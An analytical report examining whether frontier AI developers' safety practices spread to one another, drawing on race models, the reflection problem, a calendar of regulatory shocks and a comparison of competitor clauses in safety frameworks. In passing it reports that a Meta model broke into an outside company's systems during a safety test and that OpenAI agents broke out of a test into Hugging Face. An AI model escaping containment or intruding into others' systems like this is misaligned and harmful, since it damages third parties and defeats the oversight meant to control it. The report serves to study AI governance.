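# Measuring whether safety practices spread between frontier AI developers

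## What does it mean for one developer's safety practices to spread to another?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compete for many of the same customers, and each largely decides for itself how long to test a model before release, which safeguards to add and how much to tell the public. These are all safety practices, a term that covers anything a developer does to find or reduce risk from a model, including the promises it publishes. Many people who follow the industry think that when one company tests less or drops a promise, it leads the others to do the same. A stricter rule at one company might also spread. Testing either possibility requires a definition of "spread" that public evidence could in principle confirm or refute.

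### What developers publish

Outsiders learn about safety practice mainly from documents. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with building biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, lists some form of internal and external oversight and a plan for periodic updates among the shared elements. Updates are useful to researchers because they leave dated versions. METR's index of these documents, *Published company policies*, lists version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework in September 2023 and version 3.4 as the current one, with four versions dated between February and May 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reports that all five companies named above produced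 fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. A framework also records what a company promised, which may differ from what it did.

A system card, also called a model card, shows more directly what a developer does. It reports the safety tests and safeguards for one particular model. The publication lag is the number of days from a model's public release to the publication of its card. Outside bodies such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute also publish test reports, after a developer gives them access to a model, often before release. The testing window is the time they have with the model before it goes public. The developer controls both the access and the time, so a short window is itself part of the developer's safety practices.

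### Influence and coincidence

In the rest of this report, "contagion" means that a change in one developer's safety practice causes another developer's later practice to be weaker or stricter. Suppose company A shortens its tests in March and company B shortens its own in May. This is contagion if B would have kept its longer tests had A kept its own, with everything else the same. B acting after A is not enough to show this.

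Both companies may have reacted to a common shock, an outside event that moves several developers at once. On 29 September 2026 five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) and the chip maker Nvidia met at the White House and put their names to an Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight; Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Someone who counted the six signatures as companies imitating one another would mistake an invitation from the White House for contagion. (Some of the six may still have signed because the others were going to. A common shock and contagion can occur on the same day.)

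Other cases are harder to classify. In August 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported Meta's admission that one of its models had broken into an outside company's systems during a safety test. Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed similar incidents. Their disclosures may have made it more awkward for Meta to stay silent, or the three companies may have been running similar tests on similarly capable models and had similar accidents. The article's main story, that the US government was keeping its framework for evaluating models private, adds a further complication. Companies that respond to a common influence outsiders cannot see, such as this framework, will look to those outsiders as if they are copying each other.

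### Five routes

If influence exists it has to travel somehow, and each route should leave its own kind of trace.

The most discussed route is competition for customers through faster releases. A developer that tests for less time can release sooner, and a rival that keeps its longer tests loses sales or fears that it will. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, gives several reasons why releasing early might benefit a developer: user data improves the model, customers who build a model into their work find it costly to switch, and a better internal model speeds up research on the next one. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 which held that no lab could slow down alone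 because of "intense competitive pressure". The petition is good evidence that insiders feel this pressure, but much weaker evidence that anyone cut a particular test because of it. Signs of such an effect would be a hurried release, a shorter testing window or a longer publication lag within weeks of a rival's launch.

Practices can also spread through written policy, which is easier to observe. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its own safeguards because a rival's are weaker. Researchers can read the clause itself, and a company that used it would presumably give notice. The absence of a notice proves little, because a company can relax its safeguards without citing the clause.

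Influence could also work by changing people's sense of what is normal. If two rivals publish their system cards weeks late and nothing happens to them, managers at a third company may stop thinking of lateness as a lapse. This could happen without any company losing a customer. It would be hard to detect, because companies would converge slowly on the same omission, with no rival's launch nearby to explain the timing.

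Developers can also learn from each other's methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers and found that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, triple the median. Copying had evidently not gone far by the end of 2025. Learning is comparatively easy to trace, through evidence such as citations, identical thresholds and shared test suites. It would mostly make practice stricter, though a company might also drop an expensive test after learning from a rival that it rarely finds anything.

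Finally, practices can spread when staff change employers. A researcher brings methods and expectations to the new job, so the change in practice should come after the hire. Author lists and career pages can show when the hire happened. If the researcher only brings long-standing habits, the practice spreads but this isn't contagion, because the old employer hasn't changed anything. A change at one company can also cause the opposite change at another. If company A weakens its tests and its safety staff leave for company B in protest, B may become stricter as a result.

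### Rasmussen's drifting firms

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), a much older account of industrial accidents, explains why pressure of this kind might matter even when nobody chooses to be unsafe. It drew on decades of research on industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. Rasmussen pictured work as movement inside a space with three edges, beyond which the firm fails economically, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe. Inside the space, people keep trying small variations in how they work. Management pushes away from the economic edge and staff look for the way of working that takes the least effort, and both pressures point towards the edge of safety. Rasmussen therefore expected a "systematic migration toward the boundary" of safe work.

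Layers of protection do not stop the drift and can hide it. When a system has several defences, a breach of one has no visible effect, so the people responsible get no warning. Safety campaigns counter the drift, but only while someone keeps them up. Rasmussen's main example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. The people responsible for vessel design, cargo, passengers and scheduling had each economised within their own area, and none could see the whole system.

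Rasmussen's diagram shows a single work system, but a firm's economic edge depends partly on its competitors. A developer that spends less on testing, or releases two months sooner, takes revenue from the others and so moves their economic edge inwards. This leaves them less room, and the easiest response is to move towards the edge of safety. Rasmussen came close to making this point himself. He wrote that commercial success under competition involves working "at the fringes of the usual, accepted practice", and what is usual depends on what other firms do. In his analysis of shipping accidents, competition in the depressed market of the 1980s had neutralised the insurers and national administrations.

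The same account could also explain any decline in the record without one developer influencing another. Two developers that never looked at each other's practices would both drift, because each has its own investors, deadlines and tired staff.

### A model with two firms

A small model makes the difference between drift and contagion precise. Let s_i be the level of safety practice that firm i judges best for itself, on any scale where a higher number means stricter (days of testing, for instance). Let it depend on the rival's level s_j:

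s_i = a + β·s_j

The constant a stands for a developer's own reasons for its safety practice. The response coefficient β is how much that practice changes when a rival's changes by one unit.

If β = 0.5, a shock unrelated to firm 2, such as an investor's deadline, might cut firm 1's testing by one day. Firm 2 responds by cutting its own testing by half as much, 0.5 days. Firm 1 now faces a laxer rival and cuts a further 0.25 days, firm 2 cuts a further 0.125, and so on. Firm 1's cuts (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …) add up to 1.33 days and firm 2's (0.5 + 0.125 + …) to 0.67. In general, an initial change of −1 at firm 1 leads to a total change of −1/(1 − β²) at firm 1 and −β/(1 − β²) at firm 2.

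| β | Change at firm 1 | Change at firm 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.33 | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | −1.33 | −0.67 | −2.00 |
| 0.9 | −5.26 | −4.74 | −10.00 |

If β is zero, the firms ignore each other and only firm 1's safety falls. A positive β means that firm 2 becomes laxer when firm 1 does, which is contagion in the everyday sense, and at 0.5 it doubles the total loss. At 1 or above, successive responses no longer shrink, and safety at both firms falls until it reaches some floor. A negative β means that firm 2 becomes stricter when firm 1 becomes laxer. Firm 1 then relaxes further, so its own fall is the same at −0.5 as at 0.5, and only firm 2's behaviour shows whether β is positive or negative.

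A push of plus 1 gives the same figures with the signs reversed, assuming companies respond equally to a rival's cuts and improvements. They may well match cuts more readily, in which case there are two coefficients to measure. With more than two firms, there is one for every pair, and its size should depend on exposure, meaning how strongly a given rival's change should affect a developer. If a push of minus 1 hits both firms at once, each falls by 1/(1 − β), which is 2 when β is 0.5 and 1 when β is zero. The two firms move in step in both cases, so observing that they move together is not enough to estimate β.

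### When should β be positive?

The linear model takes β as given. Formal models of technology races are attempts to derive β from what the competitors want, and their results differ.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest model in this literature that bears directly on the question. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The winner gets 1 if its AI works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e. Here e is the "enmity" between teams, which runs from 0 (a team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

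Suppose that all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team must set its safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it gives up instead, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore better only when s > Δ/e, so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.6 and leaves a 40% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance. Once the lead is at least e, the leader takes full precautions and need not react to the second team.

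Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect" in which teams reduce their safety a little at a time in response to one another, which is a positive β. However, they calculate only how low safety settles, so the step-by-step reductions are an interpretation of their result.

Choi and colleagues model how firms respond to each other. Two firms each have a product that may be unsafe. A firm can rush, releasing in the first period without testing, or wait, testing in the first period and releasing in the second if the tests find no problem. Releasing untested loses money on average, but a firm that releases first alone keeps more than half of the later market if its product turns out to be safe. When testing is perfect, both firms rush if the gain from going first is larger than the expected loss, and both wait if the gain is less than half that loss. In between, each firm does what it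 expects the other to do. The lower threshold is half the loss because two firms that release together split the market, and so split the loss.

Suppose each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, a firm's liability for an unsafe product equals its profit from a safe one, the correlation between the two products' risks is 0.5, and both periods count equally. The expected loss is then 0.10, and the chance that both products are safe is about 0.33. If going first secures 60% of the later market, the gain from doing so is 0.033 and both firms wait. At 70% the gain is 0.065, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. At 90% it is 0.13 and both rush. The firms influence each other only in the middle range, which includes the 70% case. The 90% case is a race to the bottom, but β is zero because each firm would have rushed even if its rival had waited. An industry could therefore have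 terrible safety practices without any contagion between firms.

A rival's early release can also weaken a firm's incentive to release early. If the two technologies are very similar and testing is poor, the rival's release is the best available test of the firm's own product, so the firm may prefer to wait and watch. Choi and colleagues find that a rival's early release strengthens the incentive when the firm learns more from its own tests than it would from the rival's experience.

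Whether one lab's restraint spreads may also depend on the number of labs and the size of the prize for winning. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), one lab slows down a little and the others are free to respond. They slow down too if the prize, divided by the value every surviving lab keeps whoever wins, exceeds N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. Below that threshold, they speed up. The threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 15 for five, so in this model restraint spreads less easily when there are more labs. Gan's baseline has three labs and a ratio of exactly 3, so the other labs don't respond to a small change in one lab's speed, though they do slow down in response to a larger one.

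*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a firm's response to its rival as all or nothing. The firm carries on whatever its rival does when the risk of disaster is low relative to profits, but when that risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if the rival stops. The paper opens with statements from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Taken at face value, those statements describe a positive β for restraint, but nobody has yet had a chance to observe it.

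The one laboratory test with people is Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. It paired participants for a repeated race, and 338 of them entered the main analysis. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices added to the risk of a setback at the end. The researchers had predicted in advance that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful and that personal attitudes to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. Players did choose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, with odds roughly 1.8 times as high in the fullest regression, and more often when they were behind. This looks like a positive β, but it comes from an exploratory analysis, and an opponent's last move is partly a reply to the player's own earlier ones.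 It is also unknown how closely individuals playing a short game resemble companies with boards and lawyers.

### Predictions to take to the record

The models agree on some observable consequences of contagion. Responses should be strongest between close rivals, which are developers that have AI models of similar strength and sell to the same buyers. A change that reaches distant firms as quickly as close ones looks more like a common shock than contagion. Both the experiment and the Δ/e result suggest that a developer that has fallen behind should loosen its safety practices more readily than one with a comfortable lead.

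Visibility should matter too, since a company can respond only to what it can see. Release dates and system cards are public within hours, while the effort that goes into internal testing is not, so influence should show up first in release dates and system cards. Theoretical models give mixed results on whether visibility improves safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing each other's capabilities usually makes teams take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The two results can both hold, because a public ranking that shows two firms nearly level encourages them to cut back on safety, whereas proof that a rival has slowed down makes it safer for a firm to slow down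 as well.

Stricter safety practices sometimes win a developer customers, rather than losing them as assumed so far. A bank or hospital may prefer the supplier with the better test results, and then a developer that becomes stricter takes business from its rivals, which have to follow. β is still positive, but commercial pressure now favours stricter practices. However, customers pay for the safety they notice, such as reliable answers and data that does not leak. They have much less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon, because those tests mostly benefit other people. So the practices that buyers can see might become stricter across developers while the rest become laxer, at the same companies and in the same year, and the two trends would cancel out in a single index of "safety". If instead some buyers want caution and others want speed, developers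 may specialise, with one becoming stricter as another becomes laxer, and the coefficient between them would be negative.

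## Why is similar behaviour not proof of contagion?

If two developers cut their testing at about the same time, their behaviour alone cannot show whether one followed the other. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993) examines when a researcher who sees only how people behave can tell whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem. He explained the name in a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006), using the example of an observer who watches a person and their image in a mirror without knowing what a mirror is. The two move almost together. The image could be causing the person's movements, the person could be causing the image's, or something else could be causing both. Watching for longer does not help, because all of these explanations predict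 the same movements. The observer needs to know some optics. Similarly, a researcher needs to know how AI developers make decisions, because a longer list of release dates and testing times would not show whether one developer influenced another.

### The reflection problem in symbols

Members of a group can resemble each other for several reasons. One is contagion, which Manski calls an endogenous effect. A developer may also respond to its rivals' characteristics rather than their behaviour, which is an exogenous or contextual effect. For example, if its rivals all have rich parent companies, it may feel rushed no matter how long they test. Or the developers may share circumstances, such as the same laws and the same kind of staff, which Manski calls correlated effects. The difference matters because if a regulator persuades one company to test for longer, the others follow only if there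 is an endogenous effect.

In the two-firm model each firm responded to one rival. Manski's version has each member respond to the group's average, which for developers could look like this:

s_i = a + β·s̄ + γ·x̄ + δ·x_i + c + e_i

Here s_i is firm i's safety practice and s̄ is the group's average practice. x_i is a fixed trait of the firm, such as the size of its safety staff, and x̄ is the group's average for that trait. c is the effect of shared circumstances, and e_i is the effect of everything else specific to the firm. β measures contagion, γ the effect of rivals' traits, and δ the effect of the firm's own trait.

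In a large group the e_i terms average out to zero, so taking the average of both sides gives

s̄ = [a + (γ + δ)·x̄ + c] / (1 − β)

The group's average practice therefore adds no new information, because its traits and circumstances already determine it. Putting this back into the first equation gives

s_i = (a + c)/(1 − β) + δ·x_i + [(γ + βδ)/(1 − β)]·x̄ + e_i

With data on many groups, a researcher could estimate δ and the coefficient on x̄, but that coefficient depends on both β and γ. Suppose δ is 1 and the coefficient is 0.5. Contagion of β = 1/3 with no effect of rivals' traits (γ = 0) would produce these values, and so would no contagion (β = 0) with γ = 0.5. Studying frontier developers is harder still because they form a single group, so there is only one value of x̄ and one of c at any one time.

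The researcher also has to know who watches whom. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991), a working-paper version of the article, shows that researchers cannot tell from data on behaviour alone which group a person compares themselves with. A researcher who is free to choose the groups can often find one choice that makes the data consistent with pure influence and another that makes them consistent with no influence. Researchers therefore need other evidence to establish whether xAI pays attention to OpenAI, Meta or nobody. Manski lists two other kinds of evidence, controlled experiments and what people say about their reasons. Nobody can assign rivals to AI companies at random. Executives do talk about their reasons, but they have an obvious interest in blaming competitors for an unpopular decision.

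### Two worlds with the same data

The ambiguity can be complete. Suppose we measure how many days longer or shorter than usual each of two firms spends on testing.

In the first world the firms ignore each other (β = 0), but a common shock c hits both and each also has a shock of its own:

s_1 = c + e_1 and s_2 = c + e_2

Suppose the shocks are all independent and each has a standard deviation of 4 days, and so a variance of 16. The firms share only c, so the covariance of their testing times is 16. The variance of each firm's testing time is 16 + 16 = 32, so the correlation between the firms' testing times is 16/32 = 0.5.

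In the second world there is no common shock, but the firms respond to each other:

s_1 = β·s_2 + e_1 and s_2 = β·s_1 + e_2

Solving the pair gives s_1 = (e_1 + β·e_2)/(1 − β²), and the same for s_2 with the shocks swapped. If each firm's own shock has variance v, then each firm's testing time has variance (1 + β²)·v/(1 − β²)², and the covariance is 2β·v/(1 − β²)². Dividing the covariance by the variance leaves

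corr = 2β/(1 + β²)

Setting this to 0.5 gives β² − 4β + 1 = 0, whose solution below 1 is β = 2 − √3, or about 0.27. The firms' testing times also vary as much as in the first world if the standard deviation of their own shocks is about 5.1 days instead of 4. Outsiders cannot see those shocks, so they cannot check how large they are. If the shocks are normally distributed and independent from one release to the next, every statistic computed from the two series has the same expected value in both worlds, even with a thousand releases.

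The worlds do differ if somebody intervenes. Suppose a government persuades firm 1 to add 10 days of testing. In the first world firm 2 does nothing. In the second it adds about 2.9 days. There are also many worlds in between, and some in which β is negative, all with the same correlation of 0.5:

| β | Variance of common shock ÷ variance of a firm's own shock | Correlation | Firm 2's response to a 10-day push at firm 1 |
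|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 2.88 | 0.5 | −2.1 days |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.5 | +1.0 days |
| 0.27 | 0 | 0.5 | +2.9 days |

In the top row, the firms become stricter or laxer together, even though greater strictness by one leads the other to become laxer, because the common shock outweighs this response.

If the common shock moves both firms equally and they respond to each other equally, the correlation still implies that β is at most 0.27. Manski recommends first finding what the data imply under few assumptions, which usually gives a range, and then adding assumptions one at a time to narrow it. Each added assumption makes the answer more precise but less credible. Here, assuming that β is not negative narrows the range to between 0 and 0.27. Getting a single number requires specifying how large the common shock was.

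Knowing when each company adopted a practice does not remove the ambiguity. A new law might lead one company to change its testing schedule after two weeks and another after two months, because the second company's lawyers take longer to review it. The second would then appear to have copied the first, even though both were responding to the law.

### A calendar of common shocks

Many common shocks have public dates, so a researcher can at least list them and work out what effect each should have had. The list begins in 2023 with the release of GPT-4, President Biden's executive order on AI and the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England.

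The first shared deadline for safety frameworks came out of the next summit, in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which sixteen companies had accepted by 21 May 2024, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the summit in France, held in February 2025, with thresholds for intolerable risk and a plan for what to do if a model crossed them. Companies that kept this promise would publish similar documents at about the same time even if they never looked at each other's.

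A common shock can explain similar behaviour without contagion, but it can also transmit one developer's influence to another. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, before any government asked for one. If that framework shaped the Seoul commitments, and those commitments then shaped Meta's framework, Anthropic influenced Meta through two governments.

European law came next. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU AI Act. The code covers safety frameworks, reports on each model before release, access for independent evaluators and serious incident reporting. The Act's rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.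 Developers could reasonably have changed their practice at any point in the year before enforcement began.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reports that Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties are in section 22757.12 of California's *Business and Professions Code*, which requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments no later than the day it releases a new model, and can do so in a system card. Publication lags should therefore have fallen to zero at every large developer in January 2026, even without contagion.

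The same section requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". A developer that reads its rivals' frameworks to answer this is both obeying the law and responding to its peers, so the law may have raised β. The law may also have weakened some commitments, because a company that must comply with whatever it publishes has a reason to publish vaguer ones. That reason applies to all large developers at the same time.

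US federal policy has changed direction more than once. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 and signed his own in June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the new order invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. Whether a model qualifies depends on a classified test of its hacking ability, so outsiders cannot tell which releases the order should have delayed. The testing framework followed in August, but the White House had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026).

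The White House accord of September 2026 now has deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

Capability jumps and incidents are harder to date, because developers reach the same capability at different times and often learn of an accident before the public does. METR notes that OpenAI placed its o1-preview model at "medium" biological risk and judged that early versions of its deep research tool were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Other developers whose models reached that level months later would have had their own reasons to add safeguards.

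The directions in this table are predictions about each shock, to compare with what developers did.

| Date | Shock | Practices it should move | Expected direction and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 released | Capability tests, release dates | More tests, but faster releases by rivals, over the following year |
| October–November 2023 | Biden's order; Bletchley Park summit | Reports to government, early frameworks | Stricter, from late 2023 |
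| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Frameworks | More of them, bunched before February 2025 |
| September 2024 – February 2025 | o1-preview and deep research | Biological tests and safeguards | Stricter, as each developer reaches the same level |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Reports to government | Laxer, at once |
| 2 August 2025 | EU rules begin | Frameworks, model reports, outside access | Stricter, from mid-2025 to August 2026 |
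| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | System cards, frameworks | Shorter publication lags, from the signing in September 2025; wording of promises could go either way |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump's order on advanced AI | Government testing, release dates | More testing and later releases, from June; perhaps a rush beforehand |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents break out of a test and into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | Isolation of tests, disclosure of incidents | Stricter, within weeks |
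| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement begins | Same as August 2025 | Stricter, in the months before |
| August 2026 | US testing framework, unpublished | Government testing | Unknown |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Audits, internal controls, board oversight | Stricter, by the deadlines in December and January |

Most of the laws and agreements push towards stricter practice, so they could explain why several developers became stricter together, but mostly not why several became laxer. If two companies shorten their outside tests in the same spring, the likelier common causes are commercial pressure, a capability jump or drift. Which changes a law can explain also depends on what it requires. SB 53 requires developers to report how far outside evaluators were involved but does not set a minimum testing time, so it could explain a change in publication lags much better than a change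 in the length of outside tests.

There are also few quiet periods in 2026. If we exclude 30 days on either side of each dated shock, including the first planned signing of Trump's order (21 May) and the December announcement about auditors, the only periods left are 1 February to 20 April and one week around the start of November. Even the longer period is quiet only in terms of laws, agreements and known incidents, because a new model can change what every developer thinks is dangerous in any month.

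### Drift inside each firm

Rasmussen explained drift by cost and effort. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance explains why the people involved may not notice it. A practice that breaks a safety rule comes to seem normal because nothing bad has happened yet. Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen erosion in the seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable, until anyone who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that the launch was dangerous.

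Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that when an AI company's model passes its tests and causes no disaster, people treat this as evidence that both the model and the tests were good enough. It then becomes harder to argue for stricter tests next time. Pressure to release, barriers between departments and weak outside oversight all contribute to this.

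As with Rasmussen's drift, a developer can reduce its testing without responding to a rival. Suppose that each developer cuts its testing time by 5% in response to each uneventful release. After ten such releases, a developer that started with 60 days of testing has about 36, and one that started with 40 has about 24. If they release models at the same pace, their testing times correlate perfectly, even though neither influences the other and β is therefore zero.

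It is unknown how much of this has happened. Barkett and colleagues call their contribution "conceptual rather than empirical", and accept that the departures of safety researchers and the revisions of safety frameworks are as consistent with ordinary learning as with normalization. They chose Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Three disasters can show how drift works, but not how often organisations under similar pressure avoid it. The paper also cites the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that the danger is real. That incident shows that OpenAI's containment failed, but not that its standards had slipped beforehand.

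The paper does propose a test: learning should follow new safety information, while normalization should follow competitive events. That could separate learning from normalization, but it would not isolate contagion. A framework that a company loosens just after a rival's launch fits both normalization under pressure and a response to the rival. A better clue is the developer's own history. Reassurance from its own clean record should grow with the number of its own releases, and should continue while rivals are quiet. (A developer might also take comfort from a rival's lightly tested model causing no harm. The rival's practice has then influenced it, and this is contagion after all.)

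### Anticipation

Companies act on forecasts, so one can respond to a rival's move before the rival makes it. Suppose developer A decides in April to shorten its tests and launch on 10 June, and developer B hears of the plan in May. B cuts its own testing from 30 days to 15 and launches on 3 June. In the public record, B cuts its testing first and A follows a week later. A researcher who looks for B's reaction in the weeks after A's launch will find nothing, and may even conclude that B influenced A, even though A decided first. To get the order right, the researcher would need to know when B learned of A's plan, which outsiders rarely know.

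In some cases, firms influence each other without either moving first. In the middle range of the model by Choi and colleagues, each firm does what it expects the other to do, so both can rush at the same time.

Developers can also behave similarly because they anticipate the same law. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, the White House had planned to sign the 2026 order on 21 May, then postponed the ceremony and cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. A developer that expected a 90-day wait had a reason to release its model before the order was signed. Although the policy was meant to lengthen testing, it could have led several companies to shorten it in the same few weeks. SB 53 gave developers three months' notice. If one company had started publishing its cards on time in November 2025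 and another in December, the second would have seemed to be copying the first, even if both were preparing for the law to take effect in January.

### Changes in what developers report

Sometimes a practice appears to spread when only the reporting has changed. Suppose five developers all used outside evaluators in 2025, but only two mentioned it. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to state how far outside evaluators were involved. All five now do so, and a researcher who counts mentions sees the practice rise from 40% of developers to 100% within months. The developers' testing is the same as before, although their disclosure, which is itself a safety practice, has improved.

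Published reports can also mislead by becoming thinner at several companies at once, even while those companies test more. This may happen as more of the evidence goes to governments. A developer that used to publish long system cards may cut them back to the summaries that California requires. The state's law also lets developers remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe what kind of material they removed and why. Developers send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and have no duty to publish them. Under the European code, developers send full model reports to the EU's AI Office and publish at most a summary.

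## What do the developers' safety frameworks show?

Safety frameworks are the easiest place to start looking for signs that practices spread between developers, because dated versions survive and some contain competitor clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival's are weaker. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines these clauses for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. Thirteen organisations had published frameworks by October 2025, and at least six of the frameworks compared the developer's risks with those of other companies' models, some explicitly and others implicitly.

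### Competitor clauses

The clauses rest on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If a terrorist can get help with a weapon from company B's model, which has no safeguards, company A may argue that its own safeguards no longer protect anybody.

Anthropic wrote the earliest clause in September 2023. It applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have consulted governments before acting. Its October 2024 clause was much broader, and applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Five other developers added passages of their own over the next six months.

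| Developer and date | When the passage applies | What the developer promises to disclose | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless developer is about to cause a global catastrophe | Nothing specific, but it would consult governments | Anthropic broadened it in October 2024 |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | The overall risk from AI, including its own models; it would also press the US government to regulate | Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 |
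| Meta, February 2025 | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | Nothing specific | Meta issued a new framework in April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Nothing specific | Google removed this line in September 2025 |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | The model adds little to existing tools, including models anyone can download | Nothing specific | Microsoft issued a new framework in February 2026 |
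| Amazon, February 2025 | The model adds little to public research or existing tools | Nothing specific | No newer version by September 2026 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards | The change itself, and evidence that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's | No newer version by September 2026 |

Only the passages from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are full competitor clauses. Meta and Microsoft compare their models with whatever else is available, which may include a rival's model. Amazon's example of an existing tool is internet search.

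The four passages of February 2025 appeared within about a week of each other, just before the deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul. The deadline explains the timing, but not why all four developers chose to measure themselves against others. Copying isn't an obvious explanation, because their wordings have so little in common. OpenAI's clause is a more plausible case of copying, because it came six months after Anthropic's and has the same structure. In both, if a rival crosses a threshold with inadequate safeguards, the developer may lower its own, with some public acknowledgement. OpenAI added conditions that Anthropic's clause lacked. It must "rigorously confirm" the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

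Those conditions limit how far the clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards. Suppose we score safeguards against one danger from 0 to 10, and OpenAI and a rival both start at 8. If the rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3, OpenAI could stay at 8, but the clause would let it drop to any level above 3. If the rival were at 2, OpenAI could drop to any level above 2, so the lower limit falls one for one with the rival's level. Anthropic's 2024 clause set no such limit. Neither clause covers a rival that moves up to 9, so if these clauses were the only link between the companies, only weaker practice could spread.

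Because these clauses use the words "might" and "could", they are evidence that a developer is willing to respond, but not that it has responded. They can't be used to estimate β, and a developer without such a clause can still weaken its safety practices when its rivals do.

Williams and colleagues also doubt that a developer could apply a clause accurately. It would have to establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little risk. In May 2025, Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Judging a rival's model is harder, partly because companies keep some safeguards secret. A developer may therefore lower its safeguards in response to a weakness that its rival does not have.

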